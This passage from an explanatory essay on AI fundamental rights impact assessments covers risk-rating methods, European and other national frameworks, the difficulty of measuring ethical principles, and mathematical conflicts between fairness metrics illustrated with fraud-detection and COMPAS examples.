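| Exposure | Most recent immigrants have short histories | High | Medium |
| **Likelihood** | Probability and exposure combined | **High** | **Medium** |
| Gravity | A refusal can cost someone a home, or a job that requires a car | High | Medium |
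| Effort | Other lenders use similar scores, and the bank has no appeal procedure | High | Medium |
| **Severity** | Gravity and effort combined | **High** | **Medium** |
| **Overall** | Likelihood and severity combined | **High** | **Medium** |

Three measures account for the change. Before the bank refuses anyone with a short credit history, a loan officer checks their record of paying rent and utility bills, which makes wrongful refusals less common and exposes fewer people to them. Applicants who still don't qualify can get a smaller loan, so a mistake harms them less. They can also appeal and get an answer within ten days.

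The bank's exposure rating depends heavily on which group the team measures against. The team rated exposure high because it looked at the share of recent immigrants who would be affected. If recent immigrants make up 5% of all applicants, the team could instead describe exposure as low by calculating the affected immigrants as a share of all applicants. The first measure seems better for a right against discrimination, because the second would always make discrimination against a small minority look minor. The team should record which measure it used.

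The evidence also varies in strength. The bank can test the model's errors against the repayment records of past borrowers, but it has no such records for applicants it turned down. Its ratings for gravity and effort are guesses unless someone has asked rejected applicants what happened next.

The ratings in the example all rise and fall together, so they are easy to combine. If a refusal were very grave but easy to reverse, its severity level would depend on the relative weight the table gives to gravity and to the effort needed to reverse it. The method therefore avoids trade-offs between rights but still involves them within each right.

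The bank's managers must then decide what to do about a "medium" risk. Unlike an impact level in Canada, the rating has no automatic consequences. It also does not affect whether the bank is acting lawfully. An applicant can still sue if the remaining difference in treatment is unjustified, and a low rating for privacy would be no defence.

### Why a data protection assessment is too narrow

Most European organisations that handle sensitive data already know the data protection impact assessment. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, requires one if the use of personal data is likely to pose a high risk to people's rights and freedoms, which in principle covers every right. Article 27 of the EU AI Act allows for overlap with this assessment, so a deployer that has already met some of the article's requirements in a data protection assessment can add what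 is missing.

According to Mantelero's note, these assessments in practice give limited attention to rights other than data protection. Assessors also tend to justify their conclusions in data protection terms, which "largely obscures the rationale of the assessment" for the other rights (quoted in Rijo). In the bank example, an assessor could confirm that the bank collected its data lawfully, kept no more than it needed and stored it securely, without checking who was being refused a loan.

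The data protection assessment, the older form, is much more developed in the combined Catalan template. It takes up about 40 of the 64 pages, and the FRIA takes up five. The difference in content is smaller than the difference in length, because a team reuses the same rating tables for every right. But most of the detailed questions concern data, so a hurried team may well spend its time on those. The template includes an early question about whether less intrusive methods, such as synthetic data, could achieve the same results, but a team can answer it by ticking "yes" or "no".

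### The Catalan authority's tool

The Catalan Data Protection Authority, known as APDCAT, has done the most to put Mantelero's method into use. It presented a FRIA model to the Catalan parliament in January 2025, from a working group that Mantelero led. APDCAT's *Model RIA* describes the four real cases on which the group tried it:

- a system for assessing learning outcomes and predicting which pupils will drop out;
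- decision support for managing staff;
- cancer treatment based on medical images;
- a voice assistant for elderly people.

On 7 October 2026 the authority released free software that takes an organisation through the same steps. *APDCAT releases free tool scoring AI impact on fundamental rights* (Rijo, 2026) describes how it works. The user enters details of the system, selects the rights it may affect, makes the four ratings for each and records the planned measures. The program then recalculates the residual risk and exports a report. It runs offline on the user's computer, so an organisation can enter confidential details without sending them to the regulator.

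Mantelero's university concluded from the four cases that the procedure did not need long checklists, and an official at the authority said that Croatia, Brazil and the Basque Country were using the model as a reference. This is decent evidence that organisations can complete such an assessment. Checking whether their ratings were right would require comparing them with what later happened to the pupils, staff and patients. APDCAT warns that the results depend on the information and judgements that the organisation enters, so if the bank in the example had rated every risk as low, the software would have reported low risks.

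### Whether the system should exist

Like US privacy law in the 1970s, Article 27 does not require anyone to consider whether a system should exist at all. *A Guide to Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments (FRIA)*, from the human rights organisations ECNL and the Danish Institute for Human Rights, tries to fill this gap. It sets out five phases, meant mainly for public authorities, and says that an assessment must "inform deployment decisions, not merely justify them after the fact". Two other European methods include the question of whether a system should exist in their procedures.

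One is HUDERIA, from the Council of Europe, a human rights organisation of 46 countries that is separate from the EU. HUDERIA covers effects on human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council's committee on AI adopted the method in November 2024 as non-binding guidance. Assessors first analyse the context, which includes an initial judgement on whether an AI system is an appropriate solution to the problem. They then consult the people the system could affect, assess the risks and impacts, and draw up a plan to mitigate them.

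HUDERIA's risk factors are the scale, scope, reversibility and probability of the harm, and they closely resemble Mantelero's. The Alan Turing Institute (2022), a British research institute, drafted an early proposal for the method that also included a "Risk Index Number", the kind of numerical result that Mantelero avoids in his note. A number makes it easier to sort a long list of risks, but it looks more precise than the ratings it is based on.

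The other method is IAMA, the Dutch "impact assessment for human rights and algorithms". Researchers at Utrecht University wrote it for the Dutch interior ministry in 2021, for government bodies that are considering an algorithm. It is a structured discussion among managers, lawyers, data specialists and others. In the first part, headed "Why?", participants have to explain what problem they want to solve, which public values are involved and what legal basis they have. They then discuss the data and the algorithm, and after that how officials will use the output.

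In the last part of IAMA, participants identify each right that the algorithm would affect and how seriously. They then consider whether the algorithm would achieve its aim, whether a less harmful alternative exists, and whether the aim justifies the remaining interference. These steps closely follow the legal test of necessity and proportionality. Participants therefore ask twice whether to proceed, once before they discuss the technology and again after they understand the effects. In HUDERIA, this question comes up mainly at the start, although later findings can also lead an organisation to stop.

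Mantelero criticised early versions of both methods. Four ratings per right take less time than a broad discussion and make it easier for an official to compare ten systems. IAMA has the advantage of requiring a reason for the interference. Mantelero's scheme could give a frivolous system and a life-saving one identical ratings if they posed the same risk to the same right, so a team using it needs to assess necessity separately.

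These procedures will have little effect if the organisation has already signed a contract for the system. A council that has paid for fraud detection software has a strong incentive to conclude that the software is necessary. HUDERIA and IAMA work best before procurement, but Article 27 requires only that the assessment be done before first use.

### Laws outside the EU

In the United States, the White House budget office issued memorandum M-25-21 to federal agencies in April 2025. It covers "high-impact" AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Before using one, an agency has to test it and complete an impact assessment that covers:

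- the purpose and expected benefits;
- the quality of the data;
- the possible effects on privacy, civil rights and civil liberties;
- the costs;
- the findings of an independent reviewer.

An official must also accept the remaining risk in writing. The memorandum's one-year deadline for compliance passed in April 2026. Agencies were then to stop using high-impact systems that did not meet the requirements, though an agency's chief AI officer can grant waivers. Because the memorandum is an executive branch instruction, a later administration can withdraw it without a vote in Congress, as happened to the 2024 memorandum it replaced.

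Colorado's 2024 AI law required deployers, including private companies, to assess high-risk systems used for important decisions about jobs, loans, housing and the like, and to repeat the assessment every year and after any substantial change. It would have covered the private employer that Article 27 leaves out, but it concentrated on discrimination and paid less attention to other rights. In August 2025 the legislature postponed the start from February to 30 June 2026 to leave time for revisions, so companies can't rely on the 2024 text as a statement of their present duties.

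South Korea's AI Basic Act has been in force since 22 January 2026. It requires companies that offer products or services using "high-impact" AI to make an effort to assess the effects on people's basic rights beforehand, which is much weaker than requiring the assessment itself. The law also gives companies an incentive, because government bodies are to give preference to products that have been assessed. The government announced that it would not impose fines under the Act for at least the first year.

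The United Kingdom has no general AI law. In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), published on 14 September, Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights called for a dedicated AI bill, a new regulator, a ban on the most dangerous uses, and risk-based rules for others, with strong sanctions. The report followed an inquiry with ten oral evidence sessions and more than 70 written submissions. The committee also examined options including prior approval for high-risk activities and due diligence duties, which would require companies to look for possible harms and act on them. The government does not have to accept the committee's recommendations.

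The committee also objected to how easily large developers can pass liability to the organisations that use their systems. These deployers often have fewer resources and are less able to identify risks. The committee wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best placed to prevent the harm. Article 27 makes the deployer responsible for the rights assessment. The deployer knows the local setting and the people concerned but may know little about how the vendor's model works.

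## Arguments over whether an ethical principle can be measured

Rating tables and scored questionnaires depend on being able to measure how far a system respects people, helps them or treats them fairly. Many philosophers doubt that this can be done, and measurement specialists tend to think it is possible only under strict conditions.

The case for trying to measure ethical principles starts from evidence that principles alone change little. Taddeo, Blanchard and Thomas (2024), in *From AI Ethics Principles to Practices*, cite a 2018 survey in which software engineering students and professional developers responded to ethical vignettes. Those who saw a code of ethics gave answers that were not statistically significantly different from those of participants who did not.

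The ethicist Brent Mittelstadt argued in 2019 that principles borrowed from medicine would work less well in AI. Doctors share the aim of serving the patient's interests and owe duties to the patient. They also have a long professional tradition, tested methods for turning principles into practice, and courts and professional bodies that can punish them. AI developers mostly lack these. Good indicators would supply some of the missing methods, but a developer who could measure justice perfectly might still be free to ignore a bad result.

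### From a value to an answer on a form

The best-known scheme for making principles measurable comes from the AI Ethics Impact Group, which a German foundation and a standards body set up. Bertelsmann Stiftung and VDE's *From principles to practice* (2020) presents the group's VCIO model, named after its four levels:

- **Values** are general concerns that should guide action, such as justice.
- **Criteria** define when a system fulfils or violates a value.
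- **Indicators** are questions that show whether it meets a criterion.
- **Observables** are the possible answers, in order from best to worst.

The group's example for justice has five criteria and 18 indicators. One criterion is "participatory procedures", and one of its indicators is whether a mechanism exists for including the groups that the system affects. The observables are "yes, on a regular basis", "yes, but only once" and "no". An employer that consulted a panel of job applicants once, before launching a ranking tool, would get "yes, but only once". Two assessors could agree on that from the minutes of the meeting, even if they disagreed about what justice is.

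The Bertelsmann Stiftung paper acknowledges that the lower levels can't be derived from the higher ones by logic. It gives the example of a lake whose water quality everyone wants to protect. People who drink the water want less phosphate in it than people who fish there, because the fish do better with more. A chemist can measure the phosphate very accurately, but the reading doesn't determine which concentration counts as good quality. The paper concludes that people have to argue for their choices at every level.

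Its own justice table shows how easily a choice can go unnoticed. For the question about bias in the training data, the best answer requires both equal selection rates and equal error rates across groups. A useful predictor can't achieve both if the groups differ in the share of members who have the property it predicts.

The group also proposed a label like the energy label on household appliances, with a separate rating for each of six values. But energy ratings are based on kilowatt-hours, and justice has no comparable unit. When the Bertelsmann Stiftung presented the proposals, it acknowledged that nobody had yet tested them in practice.

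Waters, Mapp and Honenberger (2024), in *Decisional value scores*, propose the decision as something closer to a unit. An evaluator gives each decision a value *a*, for example 1 if the system explained it adequately and 0 if not. With *N* decisions, the ratio score is (*a*₁ + *a*₂ + … + *a*ₙ) / *N*. They also define scores for a single decision, for the total, and for the average when *a* can take values between 0 and 1.

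The share of decisions that a system explains depends on what counts as a decision. Suppose a bank's software decides 10,000 loan applications and explains 9,500 of those decisions, scoring 95%. The software also makes ten internal checks per application, which an engineer can easily follow. If the evaluator counts these checks as explained decisions, the score rises to 109,500 out of 110,000, or 99.5%, though no applicant has received a better explanation. Waters and colleagues accept that evaluators will count decisions differently for different purposes, and say that comparisons between systems are unlikely to mean much without a shared counting standard. They also describe such metrics as partial proxies for richer values.

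### Tests for an indicator

Social scientists have long had methods for measuring constructs such as social status or intelligence. In *Measurement and Fairness*, Jacobs and Wallach (2019) apply these methods to computing. They treat fairness as another construct and argue that an indicator of it must pass one test of reliability and seven of validity before people can trust it.

One of their cases concerns beneficence. US health systems run programmes that give extra help to patients with complex conditions, and use software to find the patients who would benefit most. The designers assumed these were the patients with the greatest needs, and many used predicted costs of care as the indicator of need. The table applies each test to that indicator.

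| Test | What it asks | Predicted cost as an indicator of need |
|---|---|---|
| Test–retest reliability | Does the result stay the same if the construct has not changed? | A patient in stable health should get a similar prediction next month |
| Face validity | Do the results look plausible? | Yes, since sicker people usually cost more |
| Content validity | Does the indicator cover the whole construct and nothing else? | No, because cost also depends on access to care |
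| Convergent validity | Does it agree with sound measures of the same construct? | Doctors' assessments of need would be a good comparison; another score based on cost would not |
| Discriminant validity | Does it pick up other constructs by mistake? | Yes: only 18% of the patients whom one model selected were Black, a sign that it was picking up unequal access |
| Predictive validity | Does it predict related facts that were not used to build it? | Poorly: Black and white patients with equal predicted costs were not equally healthy |
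| Hypothesis validity | Does it support what researchers already believe about the construct? | Not always: losing access to care can worsen health while costs fall |
| Consequential validity | What happens when people use it? | Black patients miss out on help that equally sick white patients get |

Predicted cost looks like a sensible measure of patients' health needs and might well be reliable, but researchers found its faults when they compared it with separate evidence about patients' health. An organisation that fills in a form about its own system seldom has such evidence, so it can easily end up checking only whether a measure looks sensible (its face validity).

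Some indicators are not even reliable. Many US school districts rate teachers by changes in their pupils' test scores. Tim Clifford, a New York teacher with more than 26 years' experience, scored 6 out of 100 one year and 96 the next, although teaching ability hardly ever changes that much in a year.

Jacobs and Wallach leave out inter-rater reliability, or agreement between different judges, because it matters less for statistical models, but it matters a great deal for impact assessments, in which people choose the ratings. If one team rates a risk to dignity as "low" and another rates the same risk as "high", there is little point in asking whether the rating is valid. Software raters need these checks too, and *Neither Valid nor Reliable* (2025) applies the same framework to language models that act as judges.

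### Contested principles

People have disagreed about fairness for millennia. Some take it to mean treating similar individuals alike, and others take it to mean equal results for groups. The philosopher Richard Arneson distinguishes four accounts of equal opportunity alone, and Jacobs and Wallach think that comparing statistics between groups could capture at most one or two of them. Anyone who picks an indicator therefore favors some accounts of fairness over others, perhaps without realizing it.

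Jacobs and Wallach reply that assessors can take a side, but should state which understanding of fairness they are measuring and then test whether the indicator captures it. This also helps to clarify disagreements. Data may settle a dispute between experts who share an understanding of fairness but disagree about the formula. If they hold different understandings, they disagree about values, and the people whom the system affects should be able to join the argument without first learning the mathematics.

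An organisation can be open about how it understands a principle and still choose the understanding that suits it. Taddeo and colleagues warn that developers may pick whichever tool fits the most convenient reading of a principle. They would have an independent board interpret the principles, with experts and representatives of those affected, including civil society. Their proposal is for military AI, where the people most at risk may live in another country, so finding someone to represent them would be hard.

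The disagreement is also narrower in practice than in theory. The economist Amartya Sen argued in *The Idea of Justice* (2009) that people can often agree that one arrangement is more just than another without agreeing on what perfect justice would be. Someone who favours equal treatment of individuals and someone who favours equal results for groups would both object to a hiring tool that ranks applicants lower for having a foreign surname. An indicator of that fault is compatible with both views, but it does not help in cases where they conflict.

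### Words that describe and judge at once

Philosophers call concepts such as cruelty, well-being, respect and exploitation "thick", meaning that they describe something and evaluate it at the same time. Someone who says that a care home's residents are doing well is reporting facts about their health and company, but also judging that their lives are going as they should. A neutral count, such as hours of conversation per week, captures at most the factual part.

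In *Democratising Measurement*, Alexandrova and Fabian (2022) set out three ways researchers can respond when the word for what they want to measure carries a value judgement. Researchers can redefine the word as a technical term without that judgement, make the judgement themselves and defend it, or settle it through a legitimate process that includes the people whose lives the research may affect.

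The philosopher Ernest Nagel defended something like the technical approach. A scientist who calls an animal anaemic may only be reporting that its blood meets an agreed definition, without endorsing any ideal of health. This works for a blood count because few people dispute the definition. It works less well if a company defines "respect" as a completed consent form and then tells customers that its product is respectful, because they will assume the ordinary meaning.

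Alexandrova and Fabian prefer the political process, and tried it with Turn2us, a British anti-poverty charity, to produce a conception of "thriving". They criticise researchers who call life satisfaction a democratic measure on the grounds that people judge their own lives. They argue that nobody asked those people whether satisfaction was the right thing to measure, or whether a scale from 1 to 10 could capture it.

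A measure can also include a value judgement openly. In 1976 Sen criticised the usual measure of poverty, a count of the people below a poverty line. The count stays the same if the poorest lose half their income. Sen proposed an index that also reflected how far people fell below the line and how unequal incomes were among the poor. The index gives more weight to the worst off, which is a moral judgement, but anyone can see it in the formula and dispute it.

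In *Can the science of well-being be objective?*, Alexandrova gives three rules for this sort of research: uncover the value assumptions in the methods, check whether they hold up across disagreements, and consult the relevant parties. Standard practice often falls short. In *Is Well-being a Number?*, Alexandrova complains that researchers test well-being questionnaires mostly against similar questionnaires or easily observed behaviour, which hides the value judgements. Validating a new AI ethics questionnaire by its agreement with five older ones has the same weakness.

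*We should not align quantitative measures with stakeholder values* opposes basing measures on consultation in its title, though it accepts that value-laden choices are common in the design of scales. One practical worry is that if every hospital works out its own measure of dignity with its own patients, a regulator can't tell which hospital treats people worse. A common core of indicators with some local additions might be a reasonable compromise, but the people who set the core would still have to decide whose values it reflects.

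### Duties that are limits

Martin, Schmidt and Hillerbrand (2025), in *Implementing AI ethics*, argue that adding up good and bad consequences leaves out part of ethics. Their example is a hiring system that filters out an applicant because of gender, when the applicant had already lost interest in the job. The decision has no bad consequences for that person. They revise the VCIO model by inserting principles between values and criteria. Values concern what is good, and principles concern what it is right to do.

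A duty not to discriminate limits what an employer may do. Hiring two women fairly does not make up for rejecting another because of her gender. Yet one of the total scores that Waters and colleagues describe subtracts the ethical costs of a system's decisions from their benefits, so enough small benefits could cancel out a serious wrong.

An indicator can also work as a veto, with no subtraction involved. In the VCIO model, indicators are necessary conditions that may not be weighed against or substituted for one another, and a result beyond a set boundary can have a "killer" effect. The group calls these boundaries negotiable, which weakens the protection if the negotiators include the company that wants to sell the system.

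Uncertainty makes it harder to apply a duty not to discriminate without specifying any amounts. Before launch, an employer knows at most how often its hiring tool discriminated in tests. If any chance of discrimination ruled out a method of hiring, the employer could use neither software nor human recruiters. Someone therefore has to set the largest chance that is tolerable. The duty can still limit what the employer does, as long as nobody raises that chance because the tool saves money.

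### Why ordinal ratings cannot be averaged

Assessors who want one overall result for a system often code its risk ratings, such as those for privacy, discrimination and health, as numbers and take the mean. The usual code is 1 for low, 2 for medium, 3 for high and 4 for very high, so a lower mean is better.

| System | Ratings | Mean if "very high" is 4 | Mean if "very high" is 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
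| A | low, low, very high (1, 1, 4) | 2.00 | 3.33 |
| B | medium, medium, high (2, 2, 3) | 2.33 | 2.33 |

A looks safer than B under the usual code, which counts "very high" as 4, but B looks safer if "very high" counts as 8. Both codes keep the four levels in the same order, and an ordinal scale records only order, so the ratings give no reason to prefer either code. Which one looks safer therefore depends on a number that someone chose, perhaps only because it was next in the sequence.

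Some comparisons don't depend on the code, such as comparing the systems' middle ratings or their worst ratings. A has the better middle rating (low, against medium for B), but B has the better worst rating (high, against very high for A). Choosing between these comparisons is a moral decision about how much the worst risk should matter. Comparing worst ratings also assumes that "high" means the same for privacy as for health. The safest comparison is between systems where one is at least as good on every rating and better on at least one. It needs no numbers, but it leaves many pairs unranked, including A and B.

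An organisation could justify averaging risk levels if it first established how far apart they are. It might ask the people affected how many "high" risks they would accept to avoid one "very high" risk. Their answers would also be value judgements, but at least deliberate ones.

### No moral answer key

A benchmark in AI is a set of test cases with a rule for scoring a model's answers. *Metaethical Perspectives on 'Benchmarking' AI Ethics* (LaCroix and Luccioni, 2022) argues that no benchmark can measure how ethical a system is. Its main example is the Moral Machine, an online game in which players choose whom a self-driving car should spare in an unavoidable accident, for instance passengers or pedestrians, the young or the elderly. A researcher could score a car's software by how closely it matches the players' choices.

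LaCroix and Luccioni object that such a score measures agreement with a particular group of people. Even if most players say they would do something, it doesn't follow that a car ought to do it. The scenarios are also a poor test because philosophers design moral dilemmas to bring out conflicts between theories, so the dilemmas have no agreed right answer.

LaCroix and Luccioni's deeper objection is that scoring requires a correct answer for each case. Moral realists think moral claims can be true or false independently of anyone's opinion. Other philosophers think moral claims express attitudes, or that they are all false. LaCroix and Luccioni don't try to settle this dispute. They argue that researchers who build a moral benchmark assume that realism is true and that people have access to the moral facts, and that they aren't entitled to either assumption.

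This is a strong argument against an overall score for being ethical, but it doesn't rule out narrower measures. Correct spelling is a matter of convention, but a test can still measure how well someone spells. Similarly, an assessor can measure whether a system meets a standard that a legislature or a patients' group has adopted, and state whose standard it is. LaCroix and Luccioni recommend talking about values instead of ethics, because that makes people ask whose values they are.

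Social scientists also measure things whose true values they can't look up. No record of anyone's true social status exists, for example, so researchers build confidence in a measure of it by checking it against many kinds of evidence. In *Can the science of well-being be value free?*, Alexandrova similarly argues that the legitimacy of the science depends on making value judgements openly and inclusively, not on finding the true theory of well-being.

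LaCroix and Luccioni have another argument that would hold even if realism were true. A system in use can meet an almost unlimited variety of situations, and any test will miss rare ones. But the same is true of brakes, and manufacturers still learn a lot from testing them. The argument shows only that a good test result can't guarantee good behaviour, not that ethics can't be tested.

### Gaming the measure

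According to Jacobs and Wallach, when school districts began using test-based scores to decide which teachers to keep, schools manipulated the scores and teachers taught to the test. Using the scores this way made them a worse measure of good teaching. A poverty count has the same weakness, because the cheapest way for a government to lower it is to help only the people just under the poverty line.

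Self-assessment is prone to a similar distortion. If a ruler is unbiased, the average of many measurements approaches a person's true height. On dating websites, though, both men and women tend to overstate their height, men more often and by more, and averaging more profiles would not remove that error. A company that rates its own product also has a motive to exaggerate, so asking ten of its managers instead of one may only make a flattering rating seem more reliable.

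Test–retest checks would not detect a team that had learned which answers score well. Consequential validity covers this problem directly because it concerns what happens once people start using the measure. An auditor can examine a random sample of cases, add questions that the developer has not seen, and compare the ratings with complaints. Each of these steps makes cheating harder, though a company with enough at stake may still find it worthwhile. Low stakes also help, because a team that uses a score to find problems has less reason to inflate it than one that needs a pass to launch.

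### Finding violations without certifying compliance

A more modest view is that indicators can show that a system violates a principle, but not that it complies. This follows from the VCIO claim that indicators are necessary conditions. A system that lacks something justice requires is unjust, but one that has it may still fail to meet other requirements.

The view fits some cases very well. An assessor can submit the same CV twice, changing only the applicant's gender. If the ranking tool consistently puts one version lower, that is strong evidence of unequal treatment. A thousand pairs with equal ranks would be reassuring, but the tool might still penalise career breaks, which women take more often, or treat disabled applicants badly.

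Many indicators in use don't meet this standard because they check conditions that aren't necessary. One VCIO question on transparency is whether the developer used the simplest and most intelligible model, allowing for efficiency and accuracy. A more complicated model with good explanations might leave everyone just as well informed, so a "no" is a reason to look further rather than a violation. Measurements can also produce false alarms. If a tool rejects three of five applicants from a small town and two of five from elsewhere, the difference could easily be due to chance.

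Of the three principles, the modest view works best for respect and for the parts of justice that forbid something. Beneficence requires more than avoiding violations, because a useless system can break no rules and still waste money that would have helped people. To judge benefit, an assessor has to estimate how much good the system does compared with the alternatives.

Organisations may also treat a clean result as a certificate, despite any caveats. A report that lists the violations the assessors looked for and describes how thoroughly they searched is harder to misuse than one that only gives a pass.

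### An argument in place of a score

In *A Principles-Based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*, Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) propose a structured argument instead of a score. Their framework, PRAISE, adapts the assurance case, which safety engineers use to argue from evidence that a system such as an aircraft is acceptably safe in its intended setting.

The top claim in PRAISE is that using a particular system, for a stated purpose and in a stated place, will be ethically acceptable. The framework defines a use as acceptable if the people affected could not reasonably reject the decision to deploy the system. The team then divides this claim into narrower ones until it can support each with evidence.

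The researchers illustrate the method with an imaginary robo-taxi service in a city centre. Separate arguments cover beneficence, the avoidance of unjustified harm, and human autonomy. Each produces a table showing, respectively, which groups benefit, which bear risks, and whose choices the service constrains. Passengers might get cheaper travel. Pedestrians might get cleaner air, but the taxis could hit or film them, and human taxi drivers could lose their jobs. Transparency supports every part by making the necessary information available.

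The three tables feed into an argument about justice, which has three steps:

1. The team removes unacceptable combinations. No group may bear only risks, groups that bear risks for minimal benefit must receive compensation, and nobody's autonomy may be unduly constrained. If the team can't achieve this, the working assumption is that the service should not go ahead.
2. It checks whether the service would entrench existing inequalities, for example because disabled passengers can't use the taxis.
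3. Specialists and representatives of the affected groups discuss the remaining trade-offs. They go back and forth between their intuitions, ethical principles and practical facts, and adjust the plan until everyone can endorse it. The council might publish air quality data and agree to reconsider the service if quality fell below a threshold, and the drivers might get retraining.

This order respects duties that act as limits, because the team removes unacceptable combinations before it trades anything off. It also lets critics dispute specific claims. A drivers' union, for example, could accept the safety evidence but dispute that retraining is adequate compensation. Given only a total score of 53%, the union would first have to find out whether and how the score accounted for lost jobs.

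PRAISE still requires measurement. The team needs evidence of how likely and how severe each harm is, and a clear diagram of the argument does not make up for a bad indicator. Porter and colleagues call the measurement of a benefit's importance an open question, and say the same of tolerable levels of psychological harm and invasion of privacy.

The phrase "reasonably reject" is also as contested as "fairness". The framework is meant to stop powerful parties from dominating the discussion, for instance by having participants imagine that they don't know their position in society. People may find that hard when their own jobs or investments are at stake. The company will usually write the argument and choose the evidence, so outsiders can challenge the argument only if they can read it and someone has to answer them.

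## Mathematical results on measuring justice

Justice has more numerical indicators than respect or beneficence, largely because an assessor can compute many of them by comparing how a system treats two groups. Several of these indicators conflict, and mathematicians have proved that better engineering can't remove the conflict.

Suppose a benefits agency uses a model to flag claims for fraud checks and tests it on two groups of 1,000 claimants each. The base rate, the share of claimants who have committed fraud, is 20% in group A and 10% in group B. In both groups, the model flags 75% of the claimants who committed fraud. Its precision, the share of flagged claimants who committed fraud, is 60% in both groups.

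| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Guilty | 200 | 100 |
| Innocent | 800 | 900 |
| Flagged | 250 | 125 |
| Flagged and guilty | 150 | 75 |
| Flagged but innocent | 100 | 50 |
| Share of innocent people flagged (false positive rate) | 12.5% | 5.6% |

The model is equally precise and equally good at detecting fraud in both groups, but an innocent person in group A is more than twice as likely to be checked as one in group B.

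### Four measures of fairness

Equal selection rates require the agency to flag the same share of each group. This measure reflects the idea that justice means sharing a burden equally between groups, whatever their records show. The model fails this test because it flags 25% of group A and 12.5% of group B. In *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, Chouldechova (2017) considers the measure well suited to hiring and university admissions but hard to justify for predicting crime.

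Equal error rates require the false positive rate and the detection rate to be the same in each group, so that people who behaved the same way run the same risk of a mistake whatever their group. The model has equal detection rates but unequal false positive rates, so it fails this test too.

The model satisfies equal precision, which requires the same share of flagged people to be guilty in each group. A flag is then equally strong evidence against anyone who gets one, so an investigator has no reason to be more suspicious of flagged people from group A.

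Individual fairness compares people instead of groups. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed it in *Fairness through awareness* (2012) as a version of the old idea that like cases deserve like treatment. The difference between two claimants' chances of being checked must be no larger than the distance between them on some agreed measure of similarity. Someone has to supply that measure, and much of the moral disagreement becomes disagreement about what it should be. If two claimants have the same income and rent but one has changed address four times in a year, whether they are alike depends on whether moving house is a fair reason for suspicion.

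Group totals can't show whether a model is individually fair. The agency could equalise its selection rates by flagging another 125 people in group B with clean records. It would then be checking them but not people in group A whose records are just as clean.

### Why the measures conflict

Chouldechova explained the conflict with an identity that takes three steps to derive. For a group of *n* people, let *b* be the base rate, *d* the detection rate, *q* the precision and *f* the false positive rate.

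1. The group contains *bn* guilty people, and the model flags *dbn* of them.
2. Those people make up a share *q* of everyone it flags, so it flags *dbn* / *q* people in total. A share 1 − *q* of these are innocent, which comes to *dbn*(1 − *q*) / *q*.
3. The group contains (1 − *b*)*n* innocent people. Dividing the number wrongly flagged by this total gives the false positive rate:

*f* = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × ((1 − *q*) / *q*) × *d*

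The false positive rate is 0.25 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 12.5% for group A and 0.111 × 0.667 × 0.75 = 5.6% for group B. If both groups have the same precision and detection rate, only the odds of fraud, *b* / (1 − *b*), can differ between them. The odds are 2.25 times as high in group A, so the false positive rate is too.

The agency can equalise the false positive rates only by giving up something else. The table shows two ways to do this, with group A's figure before group B's.

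| | Detection | Precision | False positives | People flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 75% / 75% | 60% / 60% | 12.5% / 5.6% | 250 / 125 |
| Flag more innocent people in B | 75% / 75% | 60% / 40% | 12.5% / 12.5% | 250 / 188 |
| Catch less fraud in A | 33% / 75% | 60% / 60% | 5.6% / 5.6% | 111 / 125 |

Flagging more innocent people in group B would put about 60 more of them through a check and help nobody in group A. Catching less fraud in group A would spare more than half of the innocent people the model now flags there, but two-thirds of the group's fraud would go undetected.

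Chouldechova was responding to a dispute about COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to predict whether defendants will reoffend. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labelled high-risk. Northpointe, the developer, replied that the tool was equally precise for both groups, and both claims were correct. In the Florida records that ProPublica used, covering 6,150 Black and white defendants, 51% of the Black defendants and 39% of the white defendants reoffended within two years. At those rates, a tool that was equally precise for both groups and detected the same share of reoffenders in each would have a false positive rate 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. The actual gap was wider, partly because COMPAS also detected a larger share of Black reoffenders.

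Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a related result for tools that give each person a probability instead of a yes or no. They set three conditions:

- Scores are calibrated, so that in each group 30% of the people with a score of 30% are guilty, and likewise for every other score.
- Innocent people have the same average score in both groups.
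- Guilty people have the same average score in both groups.

If scores are calibrated, a group's average score equals its base rate, *b*. Let *x* be the average score of innocent people and *y* that of guilty people. Then *b* = *by* + (1 − *b*)*x*, so *x* = (*b* / (1 − *b*)) × (1 − *y*). This gives *x* = 0.25 × (1 − *y*) in group A and *x* = 0.111 × (1 − *y*) in group B. If *x* and *y* are the same in both groups, the only solution is *y* = 1 and *x* = 0, which means that every guilty person scores 100% and every innocent person scores 0%.

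Perfect prediction is therefore one exception, and equal base rates are the other. When base rates are equal, the agency can always meet the three conditions by giving everyone the same score, though that score would not help it choose whom to check. The theorem applies however the agency produces the scores, so replacing the model with human investigators would not avoid it.

*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) traces such conflicts back to research on educational and employment tests in the 1960s and 1970s. It proves that no finite checklist of fairness criteria can certify that a system is fair. If the data on two groups differ at all, the system violates some further criterion, even if the base rates are equal. The theorem counts every difference in the data as a possible unfairness, including harmless ones, such as group A living slightly further from the agency's office.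 It is therefore a good argument against fairness certificates but doesn't show that every system is unjust. Auditors face a practical version of this problem when they correct a gap between two groups and find a new one between others, as happened when Amsterdam tried to build a fair model for welfare checks.

These results show that if base rates differ between groups, every useful but imperfect model fails at least one of the group measures. A failure is therefore not enough to show injustice, and the assessor also has to argue that justice requires that measure in that setting. This complicates the modest view that indicators can reveal violations of a principle even though they can't certify compliance.

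### The four-fifths rule

The best-known threshold for unequal selection comes from US employment law. In 1971 the Supreme Court ruled against Duke Power, which required a diploma for promotion. The requirement had little to do with the work and held back a disproportionate number of Black employees. Lawyers call this effect "disparate impact". According to *The Fairness Field Guide* (2022), disparate impact is not illegal in itself, because an employer may be able to justify the practice that causes it.

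In 1978, US enforcement agencies adopted guidelines that include the four-fifths rule. Under this rule, a group's selection rate is generally evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest rate for any group (EEOC, 2024).

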